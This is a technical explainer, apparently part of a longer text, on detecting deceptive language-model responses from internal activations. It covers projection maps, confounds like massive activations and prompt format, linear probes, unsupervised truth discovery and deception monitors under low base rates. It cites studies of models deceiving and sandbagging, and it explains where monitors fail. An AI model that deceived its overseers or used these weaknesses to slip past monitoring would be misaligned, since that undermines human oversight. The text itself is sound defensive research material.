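The measures in the previous section all compare a map with the full space. A map can therefore score well on them and still be useless to an auditor, because the largest differences in the full space may come from vector length or prompt format. The auditor partly determines which differences are largest before any projection, by choosing which layer and tokens to read, whether to centre or rescale the activations, and how to measure distance.

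### Layer and token position

Activation vectors tend to get longer from layer to layer. Ning and colleagues found this in GPT-2 and LLaMa, with a sharp rise in the last block. Late layers therefore dominate a PCA map that mixes layers, so they scaled all vectors to the same length before plotting layers together. An auditor looking for deception can avoid the problem by drawing a separate map for each layer.

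Token position also affects the activations. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to its input, and these vectors trace a helix that remains visible in the middle layers. In LLaMa, the early positions form a long tail that leads into a dense cloud. The position of a text's last token equals its length in tokens, so a map of last-token activations may just sort the texts by length. Averaging over tokens removes most of this effect but dilutes any signal that only a few tokens carry.

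### The Gemma 3 contradiction study

Vector length can determine almost everything a map shows. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) asked Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to classify 85 statements as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. The statements came in 17 families, each with a seed case such as "This sentence is false", three rewordings, and a coherent control on a similar topic. Lee recorded each prompt's last-token activation at the embedding and after each of the 34 layers, then drew PCA maps for four of these depths from activations that were centred but not scaled.

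At layer 12, the first principal component accounted for 92.2% of the variance and correlated with vector length at 0.99995. After Lee scaled every vector to length one, the first component accounted for only 26.1%.

The first principal component can mainly reflect vector length when activations point in nearly the same direction but differ in length. Suppose the lengths average 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and each vector points 3 degrees away from a common direction, each to a different side. The variance along the common direction is then about 400, while the total variance perpendicular to it is about 28. The first component, which follows length, therefore accounts for about 93% of the variance, even though the vectors may differ in meaning only in their perpendicular parts.

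None of the four maps showed clean clusters for the four labels, but a linear probe distinguished coherent statements from the rest. Lee kept each family together when splitting the data, so the probe was never tested on a rewording of a statement it had trained on. Its balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the two classes, rose from 0.50 (chance) at the embedding to 0.79 at layer 18. The maps and the probe differ partly because PCA chooses directions with high variance, whether or not they separate the classes. Preparation may also contribute, because Lee scaled each coordinate to the same spread for the probe but not for PCA.

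Surface features explained little of the probe's success. A classifier that used only the token count reached 0.54, and two that used word or character-string frequencies reached 0.49 and 0.52. Lee also shuffled the labels within families 1,999 times at layer 18. The P value was 0.0005, the lowest possible with that many shuffles, or 0.0175 after correction for the 35 depths.

The study covers only one model, one prompt template and 17 families. All 17 coherent statements are also controls, so the probe may have learned a difference between controls and other statements that is unrelated to coherence, as Lee acknowledges. This problem doesn't affect the finding about vector length, but Lee reports that correlation only for layer 12.

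### Dominant coordinates and tokens

A few coordinates can account for most of a vector's length. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) called these "rogue dimensions". They studied GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, whose vectors have 768 coordinates. One to five of these coordinates often dominated both Euclidean distance and cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors). In XLNet's final layer, one coordinate averaged 180 while the others averaged about zero. After they removed it, similarities computed from the other coordinates explained only 3% of the variance in the original similarities. Rogue dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text. In GPT-2 and XLNet, setting them to zero hardly changed the model's predictions.

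*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a related effect confined to a few tokens. The paper uses "activation" for a single number rather than a whole vector, and calls one massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest value was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. The massive values were in two fixed coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. A difference of 2,622 in one coordinate adds 6.9 million to a squared distance. If each of the other 4,095 coordinates differed by 1, together they would add 4,095, or less than 0.1% of the total.

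More recent models behave similarly. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, examined six models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Ministral 3, QwQ-32B and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. In each, an MLP near the start of the network produces the massive values when one coordinate of its input is sufficiently positive in some models and sufficiently negative in others. In QwQ-32B, this happens in the fifth of 64 layers, so an auditor who reads the middle layers will encounter the massive values.

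Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved what such a token does to PCA. Let $M$ be the squared length of the longest vector and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Without centring, the first component's share of the total sum of squares is at least

$$\frac{M}{M+R}$$

In experiments that included models with up to 120 billion parameters, the start token's vector typically grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. If one token's vector is 1,000 times as long as each of 999 others, it accounts for at least 99.9% of the total squared length. Centring barely helps, because with $n$ points it reduces the long vector's contribution by only about one part in $n$.

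These long vectors contain little information about the text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B the first token's vector suddenly becomes very long at one layer and from then on points in almost the same direction for every input. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that tokens with massive values have nearly identical vectors after normalisation. An auditor can therefore usually leave these tokens off the map.

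Dropping only the first token isn't always enough. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) reports massive values in Gemma 3 4B at ordinary words such as "polished" and "cold". It is safer to sort all tokens by vector length and inspect the longest. The paper also reports that some older Gemma models have massive values only if the input includes the start token, so an audit should include that token in every prompt or in none. Values in Gemma 3 can also exceed about 65,500, the largest number float16 can store, and become infinities in that format. Saving activations in float32 avoids this.

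Averaging activations over tokens can make the map show text length if one token has a very long vector. Suppose the first token's vector is the same in every text and 1,000 times as long as a typical one. It contributes 5 typical lengths along its direction to the average over a 200-token text, and 2 to the average over a 500-token text. The first axis of the map then sorts the texts by token count.

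### Centring, scaling and the choice of distance

The table lists the common preparation steps.

| Step | What it keeps | What it removes or changes |
|---|---|---|
| Drop tokens with very long vectors | Differences among the remaining tokens | Large values that hardly vary with the text |
| Centre (subtract the mean vector) | All Euclidean distances | The position of the origin, and so all angles |
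| Divide each coordinate by its standard deviation | The order of responses on each coordinate | Differences in spread between coordinates; noise in quiet coordinates gains weight |
| Scale each vector to length one | Direction | Length |
| Remove the first few principal components | Everything at right angles to them | Whatever those components hold, possibly including the signal |
| Replace each vector's values with their ranks | The order of coordinates within a vector | The size of the values |

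Timkey and van Schijndel compared several of these steps by testing how closely similarities between word vectors matched human judgements after each one. Centring each coordinate and dividing it by its standard deviation worked best overall. Centring alone failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions varied widely. Removing principal components worked well in many layers, but the result depended heavily on how many were removed. This is only indirect evidence for audits, because word similarity is very different from honesty.

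The effect of scaling coordinates also depends on the text. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) compared the rankings of LLaMA2's similarity scores before and after scaling. The rank correlation was 0.96 for natural English sentences and 0.65 for neutral ones.

The auditor should drop massive tokens before scaling the coordinates. If a coordinate is 2,500 at one token in 500 and close to zero elsewhere, its standard deviation is about 112. Dividing by 112 nearly erases the ordinary variation in that coordinate, while the massive token still lies 22 standard deviations from the mean.

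Cosine distance is one minus cosine similarity. For two vectors $a$ and $b$ of length one, with an angle $\theta$ between them,

$$\|a - b\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta$$

Ranking neighbours by cosine distance gives the same order as scaling the vectors to length one and ranking by Euclidean distance. Unlike Euclidean distance between unscaled vectors, cosine distance depends on where the origin is. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. If we subtract their mean, (10, 0), they become (0, 1) and (0, −1), with a cosine similarity of −1. Auditors should therefore record whether they centred the vectors before or after scaling them to length one. Centring first can also create shapes, such as the ring in the fossil-tooth data.

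Vectors that point in unusual directions can distort a map even when it uses cosine distance. Ning and colleagues used cosine distance for UMAP, and in some runs on LLaMa a few outliers still squeezed nearly all the other points into a small area.

### When length carries information

Scaling activations to length one often matches what the next part of the model receives, because many language models apply RMSNorm before each attention component and MLP. RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight, so doubling the vector's length leaves the output practically unchanged.

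Length still matters in the residual stream because a later addition of a given size turns a longer vector less. An addition of length 10 at right angles turns a vector of length 100 by 5.7 degrees, but a vector of length 1,000 by only 0.6 degrees. For the output of a single attention component or MLP, length measures how strongly that component writes to the residual stream, so an auditor who scales those outputs to length one can no longer tell strong contributions from negligible ones.

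A large value can also be essential to the model without distinguishing one text from another. When Sun and colleagues set four massive values in LLaMA2-7B to zero, its mean accuracy on five tests fell from 69% to 37%. Replacing them with their averages changed almost nothing, so the values act as constants.

The simplest way to test whether vector length carries a signal is to score responses by it. If length alone ranks deceptive responses above honest ones on held-out data, and the two groups match in token count and format, the auditor should plot vector length on its own axis. The other axes can then show the vectors scaled to length one. Lee did not report whether vector length differed between coherent and incoherent statements.

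### Prompt format and topic as the main axes

Even when vector length is controlled, the clearest clusters on a map may reflect where the prompts came from. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-14B on 750 questions, 250 each for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (inferring the best explanation). Each kind of question came from a different dataset. At layer 32 of 40, UMAP showed three distinct clusters, and a linear probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. A second probe identified the dataset with 100% accuracy too, which was inevitable because each dataset contained only one kind of reasoning.

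The abductive questions had two answer options and the others had four. This difference can't explain all of the separation, because the probe also separated the two four-option datasets almost perfectly, evidently from differences in wording and topic.

Sahoo and colleagues then used a linear model to predict the activations from the dataset, the number of options and the length of the response, and subtracted the predictions. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance, and they concluded that format explained the entire separation. But each dataset contains only one kind of reasoning, so removing the differences between datasets also removes the differences between kinds of reasoning. Accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model represented the three kinds separately, so neither the map nor the probe can show whether the separation came from format or reasoning.

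The same thing would happen in an audit that took its honest responses from ordinary chats and its deceptive ones from role-play prompts. No processing of the activations can repair such a dataset. The auditor needs honest and deceptive responses from the same source, with the same template and similar topics and lengths.

### Checking the axes for nuisance variables

A nuisance variable is a property that can affect the map but is not the subject of the audit. The following check takes a few minutes once you have the activations.

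1. For every point, record the vector's length before any scaling, the token count, the position of the token, the dataset, the template and, if known, the topic.
2. For each plotted axis, compute the squared correlation with every numerical variable. This is the share of the axis's variance that the variable accounts for in a straight-line fit.
3. For variables that are categories, such as the dataset, compute the share of variance that lies between groups. Here $z_i$ is the coordinate of point $i$ on the axis, $\bar z$ the overall mean, and $n_g$ and $\bar z_g$ the size and mean of group $g$:

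$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_g n_g (\bar z_g - \bar z)^2}{\sum_i (z_i - \bar z)^2}$$

4. Compute the same share for the label under study, such as honest or deceptive. Then repeat steps 2 and 3 within each label, because an axis that follows deception will also correlate with token count if deceptive responses are longer.
5. Plot each axis against token position, since a wave like the one in GPT-2 can have a correlation near zero.

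Suppose two responses from one dataset lie at 1 and 3 on an axis, and two from another lie at 7 and 9. The group means are 2 and 8 and the overall mean is 5, so the dataset accounts for 90% of the variance on that axis ($\eta^2 = 36/40 = 0.9$). In Lee's layer-12 map, vector length accounted for 99.99% of the variance on the first axis.

The axes of t-SNE and UMAP maps have no fixed direction, so the auditor should instead predict each variable from a point's nearest neighbours on the map. If the neighbours predict the dataset much better than chance, the map groups points at least partly by dataset.

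If vector length dominates an axis, the auditor can scale the vectors to length one and redraw the map. If the dataset or template dominates, drawing a separate map for each one is safer than subtracting its effect. If a variable such as token count dominates and varies widely within each label, the auditor can predict the activations linearly from it and subtract the prediction, but this also removes any signal that correlates with the variable. The auditor should then repeat the check, because once one dominant variable is removed, another often dominates the first axis.

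## Showing whether honest and deceptive responses can be told apart

To find out whether honest and deceptive responses differ inside the model, the auditor can test whether their activations are linearly separable in the full space. A PCA map can lose this separation because the direction that separates the classes may have very little variance.

### Variance and separability

Suppose that activations vary along three independent axes at right angles to one another. Topic has a standard deviation of 10, and the length of the response has a standard deviation of 5. On the honesty axis, honest responses average +1 and deceptive ones −1, with a standard deviation of 0.25 within each class. If a fraction $p$ of the responses are deceptive, the class means are $\delta$ apart, and $s$ is the standard deviation within each class, the variance along the axis is

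$$p(1-p)\,\delta^2 + s^2$$

With equal numbers of honest and deceptive responses, this comes to 0.25 × 4 + 0.0625 = 1.0625.

| Axis | Variance | Share of variance | AUROC for deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 100 | 79.3% | 0.5 |
| Response length | 25 | 19.8% | 0.5 |
| Honesty | 1.0625 | 0.8% | above 0.9999 |

The PCA map shows topic and length, which account for 99.2% of the variance, and the honest and deceptive responses are mixed together on it. The third component separates them almost perfectly. A threshold at zero is four standard deviations from each class mean, so it misclassifies about one response in 32,000.

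Separability depends on the ratio $\delta/s$, which is 8 here, while PCA ranks directions by their variance, the sum in the formula. Shrinking every honesty coordinate tenfold would leave the classes just as separable but cut the variance a hundredfold. Honesty would replace length on the map only if the class means moved to about ±5 or the auditor removed some of the other variation. For example, if all responses have the same length, honesty becomes the second component, and the same model produces a map with two clean bands. Rare deception is harder to see because the variance on the honesty axis drops to 0.10 if one response in 100 is deceptive.

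Plotting the third component would solve the problem in this example. In real activations, hundreds of directions may have more variance than the honesty direction, and the signal may be spread across several components, none of which separates honest and deceptive responses on its own.

### PCA maps of truth and deception

Marks and Tegmark (2023) made the best-known PCA maps of truth in language models, in *The Geometry of Truth*. They gave LLaMA-2 models simple statements, such as ones saying which country a city is in, and read the activation at the closing full stop. In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, true and false statements separated clearly on the first two principal components.

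This result depends heavily on the data. Each dataset had one template and one topic, so little varied except truth, as in the three-axis example with length held constant. When Marks and Tegmark took activations from the last word instead of the full stop, the leading components sometimes reflected the word itself, and statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false. In the 7-billion-parameter model, comparisons of numbers clustered by surface features such as the token "eighty". The direction separating true from false statements also varied with the dataset. At layer 12 of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction for statements about cities was nearly perpendicular to the direction for their negations.

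PCA does worse on more varied text. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge statements as true or false under honest, deceptive and neutral instructions. On the cities dataset, PCA separated true from false statements under all three, almost completely by layer 14 of 32. On CommonClaim and CounterFact, two datasets with more varied claims, true and false statements overlapped at every layer. Long, Fu and colleagues attribute this overlap to differences in wording and sentence structure, which take up the leading components when sentences are longer and more diverse.

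Linear probes still worked when Long and colleagues trained them on simple statements and their negations, then tested them on 14 other datasets. At layer 16, the better of two kinds of probe averaged between 79% and 86% accuracy, depending on the instruction. These averages combine two hard datasets, CommonClaim and CounterFact, with 12 sets of "and" and "or" statements, so they don't establish how separable the classes were in either hard dataset. But they are evidence against the paper's caption, which describes the overlap on the PCA maps as a sign of limited linear separability. The maps show only two of 4,096 components, and classes that overlap on those two could still be separable using the others.

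An honest model can be wrong, so separating true from false statements is also different from separating honest from deceptive responses. Long and colleagues compared activations under honest and deceptive instructions, which is closer to the audit question. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. For CommonClaim, they plotted the two features whose averages differed most between the instructions, and the two conditions formed distinct clusters at layers 16 and 32. Two dimensions can therefore be enough to separate the conditions if labels guide the choice of axes. But one prompt described the model as honest and the other described it as dishonest, so the features may reflect the wording of the instruction rather than deception.

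A map can also look like a single cloud even when one of its axes separates the classes fairly well. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) took pairs of statements that differ in one content word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and used the leading direction of the differences between their activations as an axis. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, this axis separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.795 on CounterFact and 0.656 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On held-out CounterFact pairs, the axis scored 0.792, compared with 0.854 for a probe on the full activations.

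Plots of the CounterFact activations in two and three dimensions showed no separate clusters, because the class centres were close together compared with the spread of the points (a ratio of 0.55). An auditor judging by eye would probably report no structure, although the horizontal axis ranked a true statement above a false one about 80% of the time. Some of the overlap may reflect gaps in the model's knowledge, since it completed only 32% of a sample of CounterFact prompts correctly. On 45 pairs of common facts, the axis scored 0.938 and the full probe 0.989. The difference between them was largest on a mix of CounterFact and TruthfulQA, where a single axis had to cover both datasets and scored 0.638, compared with 0.841 for the full probe. Vicidomini repeated the CounterFact test on 14 models, and the full probe beat the single axis in all of them.

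The most direct evidence on deception comes from Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They averaged layer-15 activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct over each response and kept the first 100 principal components. Cross-validated probes on these components separated deceptive from honest responses with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.95 on three datasets, two about insider trading and one about sandbagging. They then used a label-guided search to pick 8 to 15 of the components for probes trained on a fourth dataset and tested on these three. On the two harder datasets, probes using the same number of components chosen by variance did far worse, so variance was a poor guide to which of the 100 components were useful.

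A map may also fail to show the difference if it is made from the wrong layer. Boxo and colleagues found that the accuracy of probes for deceptive arguments was near chance in early layers and peaked in the middle ones, so a map of an early layer is unlikely to show a separation.

A single axis may also miss part of what distinguishes the classes. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied refusal of harmful requests, a different behaviour from deception that raises the same geometric question. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse such requests, fitted a linear map from the activations before training to those after it, and extracted the main directions of change. With ordinary fine-tuning, one direction accounted for nearly all the change in the first ten layers. The number of directions needed then rose and peaked around layer 20, where smaller directions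 were at right angles to the dominant one.

In later layers the dominant direction predicted refusal well. Pan and colleagues also found that the best predictor among the first 100 directions at each layer was nearly as accurate as a probe trained on refusals, even though all the directions were nearly perpendicular to the probe's. Components computed from the activations alone, rather than from how training changed them, failed to predict refusal. An auditor therefore can't use a map along one direction to rule out a separation along another.

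### Two groups made of noise

Using labels to choose the axis creates the opposite risk, because a probe can separate even random labels in its training data. To see why, suppose an auditor has 100 responses and gives each a random label $y_i$ of +1 or −1. A direction that puts every response exactly on its label has to satisfy

$$w \cdot x_i + b = y_i \qquad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, 100$$

These are 100 equations with 4,097 unknowns, the 4,096 weights and the offset. If the points are in general position, meaning that none lies in the flat space through any of the others, the equations have infinitely many solutions for every labelling. *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (2017) calls this complete data piling, because each class projects onto a single point. Such piling is possible whenever the number of dimensions is at least the number of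 points minus one.

The gap between the two piles can be very large even when the activations are pure noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate, the widest gap is about $2\sqrt{D/n}$ for $n$ points in $D$ dimensions. With 100 points in 4,096 dimensions, the piles are at about −6.4 and +6.4, almost 13 standard deviations apart. New responses form a single cloud around zero with a standard deviation of 1, whatever their labels, so their AUROC is 0.5 on average. *Optimal Test-Data Piling in HDLSS Classification with Covariance Heterogeneity* (2022) notes that the direction with the widest gap depends too heavily on the training data to be a good classifier.

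More data removes the problem only slowly. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that when the number of points in general position is two more than twice the number of dimensions, a flat boundary can separate the two classes in exactly half of all labellings. In 4,096 dimensions, 8,194 randomly labelled responses therefore have a 50% chance of being perfectly separable.

Chemists and biologists have dealt with this error for years, because they often measure thousands of variables on a few dozen samples. One of their standard tools is partial least squares discriminant analysis (PLS-DA), a supervised relative of PCA that finds directions with high covariance between the data and the labels. *So you think you can PLS-DA?* (Ruiz-Perez, Guan et al., 2020) applied it to random points with random labels. When there were at least twice as many variables as samples, the map showed two perfectly separated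 groups. Yet at four ratios of samples to variables, from 2:1 to 1:200, the estimated error on left-out points stayed between 0.48 and 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

The error also affects data with a real but weak signal. In *Can We Trust Score Plots?*, Bevilacqua and Bro (2020) simulated 2,000 samples with 360 variables, ten of them related to the class, and fitted PLS-DA to 40 of the samples. The classes separated perfectly in the map of those 40 but overlapped heavily in the map of the other 1,960. They found the same contrast in 838 blood samples from healthy women, half of whom received a cancer diagnosis within five years. A variant of PLS-DA separated the two groups almost perfectly in the 240 training samples, but the groups overlapped in the rest.

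Bevilacqua and Bro recommend plotting cross-validated positions. The analyst leaves out part of the data, fits the axes to the rest, places the left-out points on those axes, and repeats this until every point has a position from a fit that did not include it. The axes can flip or rotate between fits, so Bevilacqua and Bro align the axes from each fit with those of the full model before combining the points. They suggest that journals reject plots of training data unless the model predicts new samples about as well as the training ones.

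Choosing the best-looking layer is another form of fitting. To measure its effect, Vicidomini randomly swapped the true and false labels within each of the 45 pairs of common facts and reran the whole analysis, including the choice among 29 layers. Over 200 repetitions, the best held-out AUROC averaged 0.588, and 5% of the values were above 0.664. The real labels gave 0.938, well above what layer selection alone could produce. After layer selection, a score of 0.6 is therefore consistent with noise, even though it is above the usual chance level of 0.5.

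Even a held-out score can be too high if the held-out responses share their wording with the training ones. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports a probe that separated honest from dishonest activations with an AUROC near 1. When the questions were reworded, the score fell to between 0.52 and 0.59. The auditor should therefore keep all versions of a question on the same side of the split and include paraphrases in the test set.

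### Why the most prominent split may not be honesty

Labels for deception are hard to get because an auditor often doesn't know what the model represents as true. Some researchers have therefore tried to find a truth direction without labels. They write each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and record an activation for each version. They then subtract the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No", which removes most of the difference between the two words. They hope the largest remaining difference within the pairs reflects which answer the model represents as correct.

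Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a probe on such pairs. The probe assigns a probability of being true to each version, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No", and training minimises the sum over all pairs of

$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second is small when the probe is confident. A simpler method is to run PCA on the differences within the pairs and use the first component.

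*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that the CCS formula does not single out truth. For any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether they mention an animal, a probe can set $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ for questions with the property, and the reverse for all others. This makes both terms zero, so the probe scores as well as a perfect truth detector. Which probe training finds depends on what is most prominent in the activations.

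Farquhar and colleagues then tested this on film reviews with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. With ordinary prompts, CCS and PCA could tell positive reviews from negative ones. When the researchers added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest, both methods' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. PCA now sorted the prompts by the added word, as did many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy. A more realistic change had the same effect. When each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the methods predicted her opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. The PCA plots split mainly by Alice's opinion, with smaller groups for positive and negative reviews on each side. A probe trained with labels still classified the reviews well, so positive and negative reviews remained linearly separable.

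A word added to both versions of a question can still affect the result when one version's activations are subtracted from the other's. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) suggests that this happens because models also represent combinations of features, such as "the answer is positive and the last word is Banana". The combination differs between the two versions, so the difference within a pair depends on the added word.

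To fix this, Laurito and colleagues average the two activations in each pair, group the pairs by these averages, and subtract the means within each group. Averaging cancels the difference between a right and a wrong answer, so the groups form around other features. On Mistral-7B with distracting words, this raised the accuracy of the PCA method from 0.51 to 0.81, while a probe trained with labels reached 0.94. They also tried another of Farquhar's experiments, in which a character's general attitude misled CCS, but could not reproduce the result on any of three models. They acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a model's own knowledge from its representation of a character's knowledge.

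Researchers still disagree about whether further conditions could isolate the model's own knowledge. Burns has argued that only a few features in a model behave like truth, so researchers could list them and identify the right one. Farquhar and colleagues expect many such features, because representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text.

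Results since then mostly support the more pessimistic view. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of methods, including some trained on labelled easy questions and then applied to hard ones. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation and changes of tense lowered accuracy much less, probably because they are less prominent to the model. On political statements, nearly all methods followed political leaning more closely than factual correctness, even when the prompt asked about correctness. Combining many probes, or mixing labelled and unlabelled data, only partly helped. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes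 a newer method that searches for mutually consistent labels. When the target was a preference for poems that mention the sun, which the model had no reason to find prominent, this method did no better than random guessing.

Even careful pairing doesn't guarantee that the main direction of the differences represents truth. When Vicidomini mixed ordinary and negated statements, that direction had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the negation direction and only 0.16 with the general truth direction. A clear split on an unlabelled map is therefore a reason to look for its cause, and auditors can use a small set of reliably labelled responses to test whether that cause is honesty.

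### Comparing the views on held-out data

With labels, the auditor can compare several views of the same held-out responses. The table shows the expected results for the three-axis example if the auditor fits each view to 100 honest and 100 deceptive responses and then scores new ones.

| View | How it chooses the main axis | AUROC on new responses |
|---|---|---|
| First two principal components | Largest variance | 0.5 |
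| Difference of class means | Line from one class mean to the other | about 0.6 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | Class difference relative to the spread within classes | above 0.99 |
| Probe direction with an orthogonal PC | Best prediction of the labels | above 0.99 |

The low score for the difference of class means comes from chance differences in topic. The average topics of two groups of 100 responses typically differ by about 1.4, compared with a difference of 2 in honesty. Topic also varies 40 times as much as honesty does within each class, so the axis mostly sorts responses by topic. Pairing each deceptive response with an honest one of the same topic and length would remove these chance differences and raise the score to nearly 1. The first axis of PLS-DA has the same weakness because, with two classes, it is the difference of their means.

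Linear discriminant analysis corrects for the spread. If $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the class means and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix within the classes, its direction is

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

The inverse of $\Sigma$ gives little weight to directions along which responses vary widely within each class, such as topic. If there are fewer responses than coordinates, $\Sigma$ needs the same repair as the covariance matrix in the Mahalanobis distance. If the auditor first reduces the data to principal components, keeping only two would be too few in the three-axis example, because they leave out honesty.

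Marks and Tegmark show that discriminant analysis and logistic regression find the same direction if the data are unlimited and both classes have the same covariance. If another feature overlaps with truth, both methods tilt the axis away from the truth direction, which improves the separation. The tilted axis is the right one for testing whether the classes are separable, but the difference of means from well-matched data better justifies calling an axis an "honesty direction."

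PCA sometimes does better than supervised methods. Ruiz-Perez and colleagues compared how well PCA and PLS-DA identified the variables that determined the class. PLS-DA was clearly better when the classes formed clusters, especially with few samples. PCA did better when the class depended on a sum of variables and those variables were the only correlated ones. A PCA map also can't overfit the labels, so it is useful alongside a probe.

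The clearest map usually plots the probe direction on one axis and an orthogonal principal component on the other. *From Samples to Insights into Metabolism* describes a similar layout for supervised maps in chemistry, with differences between groups on one axis and variation within groups on the other. It warns that this layout can show separation even in random data. The following procedure guards against that.

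1. Divide the responses into a training set and a held-out set, keeping rewordings and responses to the same question together.
2. Use only the training set to choose the layer, compute the mean and any scaling, and fit the probe and the principal components.
3. Apply these fixed axes to the held-out responses and plot only those, once on the probe axes and once on the first two principal components.
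4. Compute the held-out AUROC of the probe, and of a linear classifier trained on the two PCA coordinates of the training set.
5. Shuffle the training labels, repeat the fitting and the choice of layer, and score the held-out set again. Several hundred repetitions show what scores chance can produce.

Small held-out sets give imprecise scores. With $n_1$ deceptive and $n_0$ honest responses, the AUROC of random scores has a standard deviation of

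$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1 + n_0 + 1}{12\, n_1 n_0}}$$

For 50 of each, this is 0.058, so an AUROC of 0.6 is within the range of chance even without any choice of layer.

If the probe separates the held-out responses and PCA does not, the difference lies mainly outside the first two components. If both separate them, the difference is prominent, and the auditor should check for a cause such as prompt format before attributing it to honesty. If the probe separates only the training responses, the two groups on its map probably reflect noise. If neither method separates the held-out responses, the model may still represent the difference at another layer, at particular tokens or in a nonlinear form, or the auditor may have too few labels to find it. To estimate whether there are too few labels, the auditor can add artificial shifts of increasing size to the activations of half the honest responses and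 find the smallest shift the probe detects.

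## Ranking responses by suspicion, and whether the ranking holds on new data

A model in use produces far more responses than people can read, so those monitoring it mainly need a probe to rank the responses for reading. The ranking depends only on each response's position along a fixed axis. A map that preserves this axis can still be used for ranking, even if it distorts every distance and neighbourhood.

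### Why the axis has to be fixed

A linear projection computes a response's position from its activation alone, so an auditor can compare today's responses with last month's. The axis also has no upper limit, so a new response can score higher than every training example.

t-SNE has no such axis, because turning the whole map gives an equally good one. Suppose responses A, B and C are at (0, 0), (1, 5) and (2, 1). From left to right, the order is A, B, C. After a quarter turn clockwise they are at (0, 0), (5, −1) and (1, −2), and the order is A, C, B.

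The standard UMAP software can add new responses to a finished map, which avoids the problem of rotation. However, it places each new response according to its nearest training examples, so a response more extreme than any training example still tends to land near those examples.

To check whether a map preserves the ranking, the auditor can compute Spearman's rank correlation between positions on the plotted axis and probe scores in the full space. The correlation is 1 if the axis is the probe direction, and it can be close to 0 if the axis is a principal component. This check uses no labels, so it can't show whether the score tracks deception. To test that, the auditor needs to compute the score's AUROC on labelled responses.

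Rank correlation and AUROC both give the whole ranking equal weight, although the auditor reads only the top. Suppose the only deceptive response among 10,000 swaps places with an honest one and drops from rank 1 to rank 101. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.9999999 and the AUROC falls only from 1 to 0.99, but an auditor who reads the top 100 responses misses the deceptive one.

### When deception is rare

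Suppose one response in 10,000 is deceptive, and a monitor catches 90% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. A million responses then include 100 deceptive ones, and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 honest ones. Only 90 of the 10,089 flags are right, or 0.9%. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of responses that are deceptive, $t$ the share of those that the monitor catches, and $f$ the share of honest responses that it wrongly flags,

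$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

Such a monitor is still useful, because the auditor finds 90% of the deception by reading 1% of the responses, though that is about 10,000 responses per million. For half of its flags to be correct while still catching 90% of the deception, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one honest response in 11,000.

A monitor with a very high AUROC can still miss most deception when its threshold is set to limit false alarms. If scores for honest and deceptive responses follow bell curves of the same width, a monitor that catches 90% of deception with a 1% false alarm rate has an AUROC of 0.995. If about one response in 10,000 is deceptive, raising the threshold until half of the monitor's flags are right would cut the share of deception it catches to about 36%. Its usefulness therefore depends on how it orders the few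 highest-scoring responses.

Small test sets can't measure that part of the ranking. If a monitor flags none of 1,000 honest responses, its actual false-alarm rate could still be 0.3%, which is more than 30 times the rate needed here.

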